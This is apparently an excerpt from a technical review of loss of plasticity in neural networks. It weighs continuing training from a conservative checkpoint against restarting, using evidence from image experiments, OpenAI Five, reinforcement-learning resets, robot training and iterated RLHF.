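A network that has lost plasticity may be unable to reduce its error on new training data, or it may fit the new data but do worse on examples outside the training set. Lee and colleagues call the first problem a loss of trainability and the second a loss of generalisability. The ResNets in the Ash and Adams experiment had lost only generalisability.

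To see what makes the loss worse, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with four pairs of networks and image datasets, one of which used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In the first phase, they trained on between 10% and 100% of the images and replaced up to half of the labels with random ones. In the next phase, they trained on all the images with correct labels. Starting with fewer images or more wrong labels lowered the final accuracy, even though the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on their training data.

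The result for wrong labels is a closer parallel to improved oversight than anything in the original experiment, because the early labels were partly wrong and the later ones were correct. Networks that had learned from the wrong labels still did worse after training on the corrected ones. The parallel is loose, because a network can fit random mistakes only by memorising individual images. A cautious overseer consistently marks down whatever the overseer cannot check, and a network can learn that rule without memorising much.

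Systematic flaws in early training can also have lasting effects. Ash and Adams cite experiments by Achille, Rovere and Soatto in which a network trained on blurred images and then on sharp ones never did as well as a network trained only on sharp ones. As with the coding agent, the early training left out information that the later training supplied.

Lee and colleagues then tested remedies on networks whose first phase had used 10% of the images and 50% random labels. Several methods designed to preserve trainability, such as reviving inactive units, made the networks fit the new data faster but did not improve their accuracy on unseen images. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, did improve it, as did data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each image. Augmentation is standard practice, but Ash and Adams had left it out of their main experiments. It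 made the gap they reported smaller but did not eliminate it. Shrink and perturb worked best of the existing methods, especially when combined with L2 regularisation and augmentation.

Lee and colleagues propose keeping two copies of the network. The "Hare" trains normally, and the "Tortoise" is a slow running average of the Hare's weights. Every ten epochs, the Hare restarts from the Tortoise's weights. On two of the larger datasets this gave better results than a fresh network, but on Tiny ImageNet, where the warm start did the most damage, shrink and perturb worked better. Lee and colleagues warn that a full reset discards useful knowledge, which matters most when the old data is no longer available. A developer who has deleted the cautious model's training data would face this problem when retraining from the base.

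### Memorisation and other proposed causes

Memorisation would explain why noisy labels do so much harm. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers often attribute the loss of generalisation to memorisation. On this account, a network learns peculiarities of its first examples along with more general features, and shrink and perturb helps it forget the peculiarities.

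Bonifazi, Chalas and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?*, looked for a more specific cause of the damage. In neural collapse, the last layer comes to represent all images in a category almost identically, discarding the details that distinguish them. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, collapse and damage rose together for roughly the first hundred epochs of the first round, after which collapse kept increasing but damage stayed about the same. Penalising collapse during the first round improved final accuracy, though they concede that L2 regularisation might have done as much. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, collapse depended so closely on the length of the first task that training time may have caused both the collapse and the damage.

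Bonifazi and colleagues also found a drawback of shrink and perturb that Ash and Adams did not. The method gave higher final accuracy than penalising collapse, but applying it ruined the network's accuracy on the first dataset before any retraining took place. Ash and Adams had reported that a ResNet keeps its accuracy unless the shrinking is extreme. Bonifazi and colleagues also added noise, which may account for the difference. Anyone who tried the method on a conservative checkpoint would have to measure how much of the model's existing ability survived.

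### Long sequences of changes

The experiments described so far change the data only once. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks through thousands of changes. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks do not get harder, so a fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no useful hidden layers, and at some step sizes they did worse.

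In another experiment, they added CIFAR-100 categories to the training data five at a time while keeping the earlier ones, and after each addition compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same categories. This time they used augmentation, L2 regularisation and a learning-rate schedule. Continuing gave better results than retraining at first. It fell behind only after 40 categories, and was 5% less accurate with all 100.

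A single warm start therefore seems to do harm only in some circumstances. In the Ash and Adams experiment, the added images belonged to the same categories as the first half, so the early training offered little beyond what the full dataset provided. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, features learned from the first few categories may have helped with the next. If a developer improves its oversight only once or twice in a model's lifetime, its situation is much closer to the early rounds, where continuing worked better.

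As accuracy fell, more of the network's units became almost inactive and the others became more alike. Dohare and colleagues countered this with continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to a tiny share of the least-used units at each training step. It eliminated the accuracy loss in the CIFAR-100 experiment. They saw similar damage in reinforcement learning, when they trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, an algorithm that developers also use for RLHF. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, although the task had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

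Dropout, a common way to improve generalisation, switches off random units during training. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, found that it raised the accuracy of warm-started and fresh networks by similar amounts, so the gap between them stayed about the same. They proposed replacing each ReLU with a unit that passes on only positive values with probability p, and only negative values otherwise. At p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU, and at p = 0.5 it behaves on average like a linear unit. Values of p between these keep the network closer to a linear one, and linear networks do not appear to lose plasticity.

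With this change, the gap on CIFAR-100 fell from 10.9 percentage points to 3.3. When Park and colleagues added categories in 20 stages, continuing outperformed retraining from scratch throughout. They tested their method on small image networks and Atari games. It has to be in place during the first round of training, so a developer who already has a conservative checkpoint would find it easier to use a remedy that can be applied afterwards, such as shrink and perturb.

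### Making the change gradual

The developer does control how abruptly training changes. Liu and Mou point out that most plasticity experiments switch tasks all at once, and tested whether this makes the damage look worse. In one experiment, a small network learned random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. With abrupt switches, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. Blending the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2% kept accuracy nearly perfect for most of the experiment, while larger steps preserved less of it.

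The same approach worked on artificial text tasks with a single block of T5-small, a small language model. Liu and Mou trained on a mixture of old and new examples instead of blending labels, and gradually raised the proportion of new examples. The developer of the coding agent could similarly use the old rules to score fewer and fewer of the agent's answers and the new review tools to score more.

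In their mathematical explanation, they assume that each small change deforms the loss slightly, so the lowest point near the current weights also moves slightly and training can follow it. This keeps the network trainable, but it does not ensure that the network finds the best solution to the new task. For the coding agent, the nearby solution may be a better version of the plain routine. A gradual change would also keep penalising the compact routine for part of the run.

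### Language models of different sizes

Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models impossible because one training run costs millions of dollars. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied a range of smaller models instead. They trained eight GPT-style models, with between 5 million and 314 million non-embedding parameters, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. They used 5 billion tokens of each language before moving to the next, and returned to English after Russian.

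After each cycle, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded it. Learning other languages helped with Vietnamese at first, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The two smallest models began to slow right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The largest model first improved by more than 1.5%. They describe the loss of plasticity as relatively small, and it was sometimes hard to detect because some languages helped more than others.

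They fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks and P is the number of parameters. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the model's size multiplies the amount of training before the decline by only about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This agrees with Springer and colleagues, who found that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but saw no consistent effect in 7-billion-parameter models at 2 trillion. The formula's fit is rough, with several outliers, and the 7-billion prediction is for a model 22 times as large as any trained in the study that produced the formula.

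Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together throughout training, much as in ordinary pretraining, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting point after 475 billion tokens with mixed languages, compared with 320 billion when the language changed abruptly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured inactive units, the size of the weights and how widely the attention layers spread their attention. None of these explained the decline in every model. For example, the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

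### Random weights and the pretrained base

Ash and Adams say their findings are consistent with the usefulness of pretraining. To see where warm starts stop helping, they trained a ResNet on one image dataset and then on varying amounts of another. Starting from the trained network was often better when there was little new data, but a fresh network frequently overtook it when there was more. When the two datasets were very different, a fresh start was sometimes better with any amount of new data. They could not predict in advance the amount at which a fresh start would become better. Fine-tuning uses very little data compared with pretraining, so it falls in the range where a warm start helps. The developer gets that help whether it continues from the conservative checkpoint or retrains from the pretrained base.

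A fair test would start both routes from the same pretrained base, but none of the image experiments does this. The multilingual study comes closer because it compares later checkpoints of a model with an earlier one. It found that the later checkpoints can be worse at learning.

The multilingual study's formula gives little reason to expect a large benefit from returning to the base, though. Suppose fine-tuning adds 5% to the tokens a model has trained on. If plasticity depends mainly on that total, the base and the conservative checkpoint have almost the same amount of it left, and a developer whose model has already begun to decline would recover little by going back. The argument is weaker for developers that, like Cursor, spend heavily on post-training. It also assumes that a token of reinforcement learning affects plasticity about as much as a token of pretraining, which the study did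 not test.

Memorisation is also likely to be less of a problem in reinforcement learning than in the image experiments. Lee and colleagues went through their smallest training sets 1,000 times. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers, so it has fewer fixed examples to memorise, although the prompts may repeat. SFT is closer to the image experiments because it trains on fixed examples.

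In the multilingual experiments, small models lost plasticity after much less training than large ones, so trying both routes on a small model first could mislead the developer. If a small conservative model stalls because it has lost plasticity, a larger one given the same amount of training may not, and the developer could restart unnecessarily. A model can also stall because the agent never produces the compact routine, and these experiments don't show how that problem changes with model size.

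## Game and robot agents that were restarted

Agents that play games or control robots resemble the coding agent more closely than image classifiers do, because they learn from reward and their behaviour determines their training data. In several projects, developers trained such an agent for days or months, restarted training from older or random weights, and reported the results.

### OpenAI Five and weight surgery

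OpenAI trained its agent OpenAI Five to play the computer game Dota 2 twice, once through ten months of continual changes and once from scratch. In the game, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. The agent made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute match, and it learned by playing against its current and past versions, using the PPO algorithm. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a first run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. This run had used about 770 PFlops/s-days of compute when the agent beat the world champions. (One PFlops/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) The agent then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them.

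The setup kept changing during those ten months. Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions with different rules and items. The team gave the agent more heroes, actions and observations, and in August 2018 doubled the size of its main layer, which took the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. After many of these changes, the old network's inputs or layers were the wrong size for the new setup. The team edited the weights so that the new network would play as well as the old one, then continued training. They called this surgery and performed it more than twenty times, about once every two weeks.

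The simplest kind of surgery adds units to a layer. Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂. To make y longer, the team added random rows to W₁ and B₁, and columns of zeros to W₂. The new units produce random values, but the next layer multiplies them by zero, so z is unchanged. Further training changes the zeros if the new units are useful. The added rows have to be random because identical units would receive identical updates and stay identical. New observations can be added the same way, with weights that start at zero.

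Some changes could only approximately preserve the agent's behavior. One was adding units to the main layer, which is recurrent, meaning its output at one step is part of its input at the next. Large random weights would have disrupted the agent's play, and zeros would have left the new units identical. The team used the largest random weights that did not noticeably lower the agent's skill.

New actions posed a different problem, because the old network had never learned when to use them. The team first gave the agent control of "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game for gold, in every training game at once. The agent used buyback worse than the script that had previously controlled it, and its whole strategy shifted to suit games in which everyone misused buyback. The team then introduced such changes gradually, increasing the share of training games that included them from zero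 to 100%. Liu and Mou later tested similar gradual task changes.

Surgery could add parts to the network but rarely remove them. A set of 128 learned numbers was left over from an abandoned experiment. When a team member set them to zero, the agent won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues believe training had not made this change because it raised the win rate without raising the reward.

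### Rerun

In May 2019, the team started training a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final game version, observations and network architecture from the start. After two months and 150 PFlops/s-days, about 20% of the compute used for OpenAI Five, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The team then stopped training, although they believed Rerun would have kept improving. They acknowledge that OpenAI Five, the continued agent, had levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

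"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" nevertheless defends the decision to continue. By a simple estimate, restarting instead of performing each of twenty major surgeries, at two months per restart, would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40, though the team would probably have made fewer changes. The setup changed every week or two, so a restarted agent would have been out of date long before it played well. The team also switched to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, which left no time for a restart. Continuing gave them a strong agent at all times, so they could test features that matter only at a high level of play. The long run also produced the final setup and the lessons they needed to train Rerun from scratch. They see little need for surgery when a setup is complete and well understood from the start.

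The average stretch of training between surgeries used about 39 PFlops/s-days (770 divided by 20), roughly a quarter of what Rerun used. By the threshold from the earlier calculation, 1 − c/r, it made sense in the middle of the project to try continuing first unless the chance of a stall was above about 74%. This figure is rough because each stretch of training also made the agent better in general.

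A developer whose oversight has improved once, and who expects no further changes soon, is closer to the team's position in May 2019. The team had already used 770 PFlops/s-days to train the old agent, so the choice depended on whether that agent could reach Rerun's level with less than 150 more. Its performance had already levelled off.

The comparison cannot show why the restarted agent did better. There was only one run of each kind, so luck may have played a part, and the runs differed in many ways besides their starting weights. Rerun also started from random weights, not from a pretrained base. The reward differed little between the runs because the team wrote the reward function at the start of the project and later made only minor tweaks, apart from adjusting how much each hero shared in its teammates' rewards. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer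 replaces a flawed reward with a better one.

The training settings differed too. For Rerun, the team planned a simple schedule that changed four of them. OpenAI Five had gone through months of experiments, including hurried changes to its learning rate in the days before a tournament. Its final learning rate was a fiftieth of Rerun's initial one, which may have been enough to slow its progress. Lingering effects of surgery or a loss of plasticity like the one in the supervised experiments could also have slowed it.

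### What the two Dota 2 runs learned to avoid

The Dota 2 agents had a problem much like the coding agent's. Early in training, they were too weak to kill Roshan, a powerful monster, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. The team therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that it was sometimes very easy to kill. Similarly, the coding agent's training could include tasks on which even a clumsy version of the compact routine earns a high reward. The agent would still have to attempt the routine occasionally for this to work. The team also did not report how well randomizing Roshan's health worked on an agent that was already avoiding Roshan.

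Rerun's agents became less skilled when they began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. Rerun kept improving only when the researchers repeated the experiment without the item. OpenAI Five did not have this problem, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this is because it received the Rapier late, after its heroes had begun to share their rewards fully. A developer who repeats fine-tuning with all the final materials at once could likewise lose some benefit of the original order, and should keep the conservative checkpoint until the new model has proved better.

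### Resetting the network and keeping its data

OpenAI restarted the whole network and had it play new games. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) reset all or part of an agent's network but kept its replay buffer, the store of past interactions on which the agent repeatedly trains. This allowed them to tell whether the problem was in the network or the data. Primacy bias is a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning.

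In an extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to run collect 100 interactions and train on them for 100,000 updates. It then went back to normal training, but had not recovered after almost a million new interactions. No one would train a robot this way in practice, so they also tried a milder version, with nine updates per step throughout training. That agent also did badly. It had collected good data but could not learn from it. When they gave the same data to a new agent with the same settings and random weights, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance.

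Another agent had to swing up a pole and received a reward only when it succeeded. It reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts and still learned nothing, while an agent with periodic resets learned to do the task almost perfectly. This suggests that the coding agent may not learn to write the compact routine just by producing it now and then. However, the pole agent failed because of its value function, a network that predicts future reward, and GRPO has no such network.

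Nikishin and colleagues then applied regular resets to three existing algorithms. The scores below are averages over the middle half of results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Atari scores are on a different scale from the others.

| Algorithm and tasks | What they reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
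| SAC, simulated robots | Whole network, every 200,000 steps | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

The averages rose by 26% to 34%, although the intervals for SAC overlap. Performance dropped after each reset, but it recovered within a few thousand steps on tasks where the bias was not a problem. The replay buffer made this recovery possible, and emptying it at each reset seriously harmed performance. Penalising large weights or using dropout worked less well than resetting.

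Resets helped most when the agent trained many times on the same data. They more than doubled SAC's score at 32 updates per step. For language models, training repeatedly on the same data, like memorisation, is probably more of a problem in SFT than in reinforcement learning.

For the Atari agents, resetting only the last layer worked best. Nikishin and colleagues think this is because much of what these agents learn is in the features that their earlier layers extract. Returning to the pretrained base is also a partial reset, since it undoes the fine-tuning but keeps the features from pretraining. It is therefore much milder than restarting from random weights, as Rerun did.

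### Using the old agent as a teacher

Two of the same researchers also worked on *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), which argues against training every agent from random weights, because starting over is usually too expensive for large projects and shuts smaller laboratories out of hard problems. The paper cites OpenAI Five as an example of reuse but considers its method, surgery, too limited because it cannot convert one type of network into a very different one.

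The simplest way to reuse a network is to keep training it. Agarwal and colleagues took DQN, an early Atari agent that had almost stopped improving after 200 million frames of play. Continuing with the same learning rate did not help, but with a lower one, its score rose by 50% after one million more frames. When they also changed the optimiser and the way the agent estimated future reward, it needed 20 million frames to match an agent trained from scratch for 400 million, which cut the training time from a week to a few hours. A developer whose continued run stalls should therefore try other training settings before concluding that the weights are the problem.

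However, further training sometimes failed. In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, the continued agent's performance declined after 15 million steps and eventually collapsed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that prolonged training may have reduced the network's capacity to learn.

Their own method, QDagger, discards the old weights but uses the old agent as a temporary teacher. The student is a new network, which trains on a combination of two losses:

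L = L_RL + λ L_imitation

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and L_imitation measures how much the student's choices differ from the teacher's. The student first trains on data the teacher collected, then on its own experience. During the second phase, λ falls to zero, so the student can eventually choose differently from the teacher wherever that earns more reward.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on ten Atari games, with three runs per game. The teacher had trained for 400 million frames. Each student trained for 10 million, with no help from the teacher after the first 6 million. On a scale where the teacher scores 1, a student without a teacher scored about 0.39. QDagger students beat the teacher in 75% of runs. None of the five other methods they tried beat the teacher overall, and two got much worse once the teacher's influence ended.

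In a separate test with a constant λ, a larger student network improved on its teacher but soon levelled off. A KL penalty against the conservative checkpoint has a similar effect.

The advantage over a fresh start did not always last. On the humanoid task, a student trained with a teacher was ahead for the first 10 million steps, but a student trained without one eventually caught up. The teacher saved 10 to 12 hours of training but did not improve the final result.

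The old weights were more valuable in a third test, steering simulated balloons through the stratosphere. The teacher had trained for 40 days, and no agent trained from scratch matched it within the 50,000 episodes allowed. One QDagger student matched the teacher and another beat it, but training the teacher further gave the best results. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's original training, which covered a wider range of conditions than the students had available. A conservative checkpoint may similarly contain useful abilities from training data or environments that the developer no longer has.

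For the coding agent, the developer could start from the pretrained base and use the conservative checkpoint as a temporary teacher. This might restore most of the agent's skills quickly, but it would also teach the new model to avoid the compact routine. By the time λ reached zero, the model might use the routine too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward it. The developer could limit the imitation to tasks where the old caution made no difference, if it knows which tasks those are. Agarwal and colleagues did not test teachers that had learned to avoid a useful strategy under a flawed reward, though they warn that reuse can carry forward bias and other undesirable traits. They also found that two teachers with similar scores produced students of different quality.

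### Robots that return to a saved checkpoint

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, goes back to a pretrained model in every round of training. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot's arms. Its pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots. To teach it a task such as folding laundry or making espresso, the team fine-tunes it on demonstrations and then repeats these steps:

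1. The robot attempts the task with the latest policy. A person sometimes takes over to correct it, and people record whether each attempt succeeded.
2. The team adds the new attempts to all the earlier data for the task.
3. Starting from a pretrained value function, the team trains a new one on all of this data to predict how long the robot will take to succeed.
4. The value function labels actions as positive or negative according to how much they improved the robot's prospects. Human corrections always count as positive.
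5. The team trains a new policy from the pretrained checkpoint on all the data, with the labels as an extra input. When the robot later performs the task, the policy receives the positive label.

The next round uses the latest policy's data but not its weights. Amin and colleagues found this useful for avoiding drift over several rounds, but they say continuing from the latest model might also work, and they don't report a comparison. On some of the hardest tasks, their method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, but those gains are relative to earlier stages of training. A single round often produced a large improvement, which leaves little time for drift to build up.

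This procedure starts from a pretrained checkpoint, so it is closer than Rerun to the choice a language model developer faces. It also shows that a team can routinely restart a large model when the repeated stage is fairly small.

Larchenko (2026), an independent researcher, used a less systematic version in the LeHome Challenge 2026, a competition in which two-armed robots fold clothes. *Learning to Fold* describes how he trained a policy and collected data with it, then went back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained that on everything collected since. He did this three times in the simulated round and once in the real-robot round. He placed first of 62 teams in simulation, with a 79.6% success rate, and second in the real-world final.

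Larchenko reports that these rollbacks reliably freed the policy from local optima, which are solutions that small changes cannot improve. He suggests that they worked because the older checkpoint met a large and varied batch of new data all at once, whereas the latest policy had developed alongside that data. But he calls his report an engineering case study and ran no controlled test of the rollbacks, so a change of learning rate or more training from the latest checkpoint might also have freed the policy. He also says that his training method mostly shifts probability towards good actions that the policy already produces, and discovers few new ones. A rollback like this would help the coding agent only if the older checkpoint or the data contained the compact routine.

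### Old data and new judgements

Nikishin and colleagues discarded an agent's weights but kept its experience, as did the robot developers, and OpenAI kept the improved setup. A developer who abandons the conservative checkpoint can likewise keep the answers from its training but has to replace the old reviewers' scores.

The robot projects handle this by rescoring old data. Amin and colleagues relabel all of theirs with a new value function in each round, and before every round of training, Larchenko recalculated how good each past action was. The developer of the coding agent could likewise use the new review tools to rescore the agent's old answers. The most useful answers would be from the start of the cautious training, before the agent had learned to avoid the compact routine. At the original rate of 1%, about ten of the first 1,000 answers to sorting tasks would use the routine, and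 the old reviewers would have marked them down. The developer would have these answers only if it saved them as well as the checkpoints.

How the developer can use the rescored examples depends on the training algorithm. PPO works best on data from the current policy. Berner and colleagues found that training slowed significantly when the data was about eight versions old, or a few minutes in their system, and that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The robot methods can use much older data, although Larchenko gradually reduced its share in training. For a language model, the developer could use the rescored examples in SFT and then go back to reinforcement learning on fresh answers.

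The same examples could also be used to train the conservative checkpoint further, so having good data is not in itself a reason to restart. Restarting is worthwhile if the conservative checkpoint learns less from that data than an earlier one would, as happened with the four-legged robot. The developer could check this by giving both checkpoints the same short round of SFT and comparing how often each then writes a sound compact routine on new tasks.

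## Experiments in which the reward model improves

The Dota 2 and robot projects changed many things between training runs, but rarely the reward. In iterated RLHF, each round adds comparisons of the latest policy's answers, so the reward model usually becomes more accurate. Wolf and colleagues used this setting to compare continuing from the latest policy with going back to an earlier checkpoint. Their experiment is the closest controlled test of the choice the coding agent's developer faces.

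### Four rounds and three starting points

The policy was Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example answers to produce an SFT checkpoint. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained the policy on scores from a smaller reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, which had learned from the gold model's choices. Every 300 steps, they used the gold model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions, so they could see when the small model's scores stopped reflecting quality.

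Each round had three steps:

1. The policy from the previous round wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them.
2. The researchers trained a new small reward model on these choices, often together with choices from earlier rounds. It always began from the same initial weights.
3. The policy trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for most settings and four for one of them.

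The starting point for the policy in step 3 was one of the things they varied. In one version, every round began from the SFT checkpoint, as Anthropic had done in 2022. In another, it began from the policy that the last round had produced. The remaining version interpolated, using the mixture of weights described earlier:

start_k = (1 − η) × start_(k−1) + η × end_(k−1)

Here start_k and end_k are the weights at the start and end of round k. The first round starts from the SFT checkpoint. If η is 0.5, the second round starts halfway between the SFT checkpoint and the first trained policy. The third starts from a mix of 25% SFT checkpoint, 25% first policy and 50% second policy, and in the fourth the SFT checkpoint's share falls to 12.5%. Wolf and colleagues do not report their value of η.

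In all three versions, the latest policy wrote the answers for the next set of comparisons. So even when a new policy started from the SFT checkpoint rather than its predecessor's weights, its reward model had been trained on comparisons that included the predecessor's mistakes.

### Which policies recovered

Restarting from the SFT checkpoint was the most robust choice. When the reward model was also trained on comparisons from all rounds so far, the gold score rose each round, though only slightly after the third. In the first round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 from the SFT checkpoint ended up with negative gold scores, but in the fourth, restarted policies still had positive scores at that distance.

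Continuing from the last policy worked worst. The policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round used a newly trained reward model. Policies that went back to the SFT checkpoint, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policies' poor results to falling entropy. After so much optimisation, these policies wrote a narrow range of answers, so there was little variation for a better reward model to score.

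Interpolation improved steadily on average but had not caught up with the SFT start by the fourth round. Despite the average improvement, a few seeds that overoptimised badly early on did not recover. Interpolation did considerably better with the 160-million-parameter reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest two reasons: a more accurate reward model gives better guidance for recovery, and policies overoptimise larger reward models less severely, so less damage carries into the next round. They think interpolation might match or overtake the SFT start after more rounds, but they ran only four.

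They also caution that always restarting limits what the policy can gain. In each round, the policy has to relearn earlier improvements before it can add to them, and a long series of restarts may never reach what sustained optimisation could if it stayed stable.

No combination of settings removed overoptimisation entirely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had predicted that iterated RLHF would reduce extremal overoptimisation but not regressional overoptimisation. Extremal overoptimisation happens when the policy produces unusual answers that the reward model wasn't trained on, and training it on comparisons of those answers can correct the problem. Regressional overoptimisation happens because any imperfect score contains some noise, so selecting the highest-scoring answers also favours those whose scores are too high by chance. More rounds do not remove this noise, so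 a developer who restarts still has to decide when to stop training.

The average score is a poor guide to that decision. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of the small model's scores with the gold model's, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round the two distributions diverged again once the policy moved far enough, even in later rounds where the averages stayed close.

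### What else differed between the runs

The continued and restarted policies differed in their reward models' training data as well as their starting weights, because from the second round on that data included each policy's own answers. A continued policy that had already gone wrong supplied poor answers, and its next reward model learned mostly to rank those, so some of the failure may have come from the data. Nikishin and colleagues separated the two causes in their robot experiments by giving a failed agent's data to a new network. The equivalent here would be to train the SFT checkpoint against a reward model from one of the failed runs, which Wolf and colleagues do not report doing.

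Every policy also trained for 6,000 steps per round, wherever it started, so continuing saved no compute. By the end of the fourth round, a continued policy had trained for 24,000 steps and a restarted one for 6,000. A developer who continues in order to save compute would run far fewer steps, giving the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model.

The KL penalty probably had little effect on the result. Its strength, β, was 0.0001, so a policy that moved 200 units of KL divergence away from its reference lost only 0.02 in reward. With a penalty that weak, the choice of reference checkpoint hardly matters during a run of this length.

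### Where the coding agent's case differs

The coding agent's checkpoint is conservative, unlike the overoptimised checkpoints that failed to recover, but it could still share their low entropy. The developer can measure this by sampling many answers to the same prompts from the conservative and SFT checkpoints and comparing how varied each checkpoint's answers are.

The gold model had the same preferences in all four rounds, and oversight improved because the small reward models became better at predicting them. In the coding agent's case, by contrast, the new review tools give a different verdict on the compact routine than the old reviewers did. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best for Wolf and colleagues because the early choices were still correct. If the coding agent's developer pooled old and new comparisons without rescoring the old ones, the reward model would be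 trained on contradictory verdicts about the compact routine.

Combining reward models carries a similar risk. Wolf and colleagues tried both averaging the scores of all the reward models trained so far and taking the lowest score. With the larger reward models, both methods had come close to the results of pooling the data by the fourth round. But if the developer of the coding agent took the lowest score, a single old reward model that gave the compact routine a low score would keep the routine's reward down, regardless of the new tools' results.

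The restarted policies kept their SFT, so the result supports restarting from a checkpoint before reinforcement learning but is not evidence for or against redoing SFT.

Interpolation might suit a conservative checkpoint better than it suited the overoptimised seeds, because much of what the checkpoint has learned is worth keeping. But it would only partly restore the compact routine. In the earlier example, the SFT checkpoint, like the base, might write the routine 1% of the time, and cautious training divided its odds by about 148. Suppose that moving halfway between the SFT and conservative weights also moves the model's raw scores halfway. The odds would then be about 12 times lower than at the SFT checkpoint, for a probability of 0.08%. The routine would have about a 5% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 47% from the SFT checkpoint and 0.4% from the conservative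 one. Real networks do not interpolate this neatly, so the developer would have to sample from the interpolated model and count how often the routine appears.

### Whether stopping earlier would help

Wolf and colleagues conclude that early stopping is important when a round starts from anything other than the SFT checkpoint. They did not test continuing from policies that had been stopped early, but several of their results suggest that this would have worked better. Gold scores in the first round fell only after the policy had moved a long way, so an earlier checkpoint would have carried less overoptimisation into the next round. Interpolation, which undoes part of each round's movement, recovered on average where full continuation did not. It worked better still with larger reward models, which led to milder overoptimisation.

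It is hard to know when to stop training. In the experiment, researchers could use the gold model to find where quality peaked. A developer whose overseers cannot judge some of the answers has no such measure for those answers, and may have to fix a KL distance in advance, knowing it is probably too short or too long. For a conservative checkpoint, choosing a shorter distance has an additional benefit, because training that stops early has had less time to suppress the strategies overseers could not check. More of those strategies would then remain for the developer to work with when better tools arrive.

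### Continuing while the reference moves

Ackermann and colleagues found conditions under which continuing works well. They kept training the same policy, but every 200 steps they made its current weights the new reference for the KL penalty. They call this a reference reset, although the policy itself is not reset. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests long continuation rather than improved oversight.

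The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters was used in place of a human judge, and the reward model used for training was fitted to about 278,000 of this judge's comparisons. The table gives the share of summaries that the judge rated above a human-written one.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
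| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the models and made almost no difference for the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets did better than the larger one without them.

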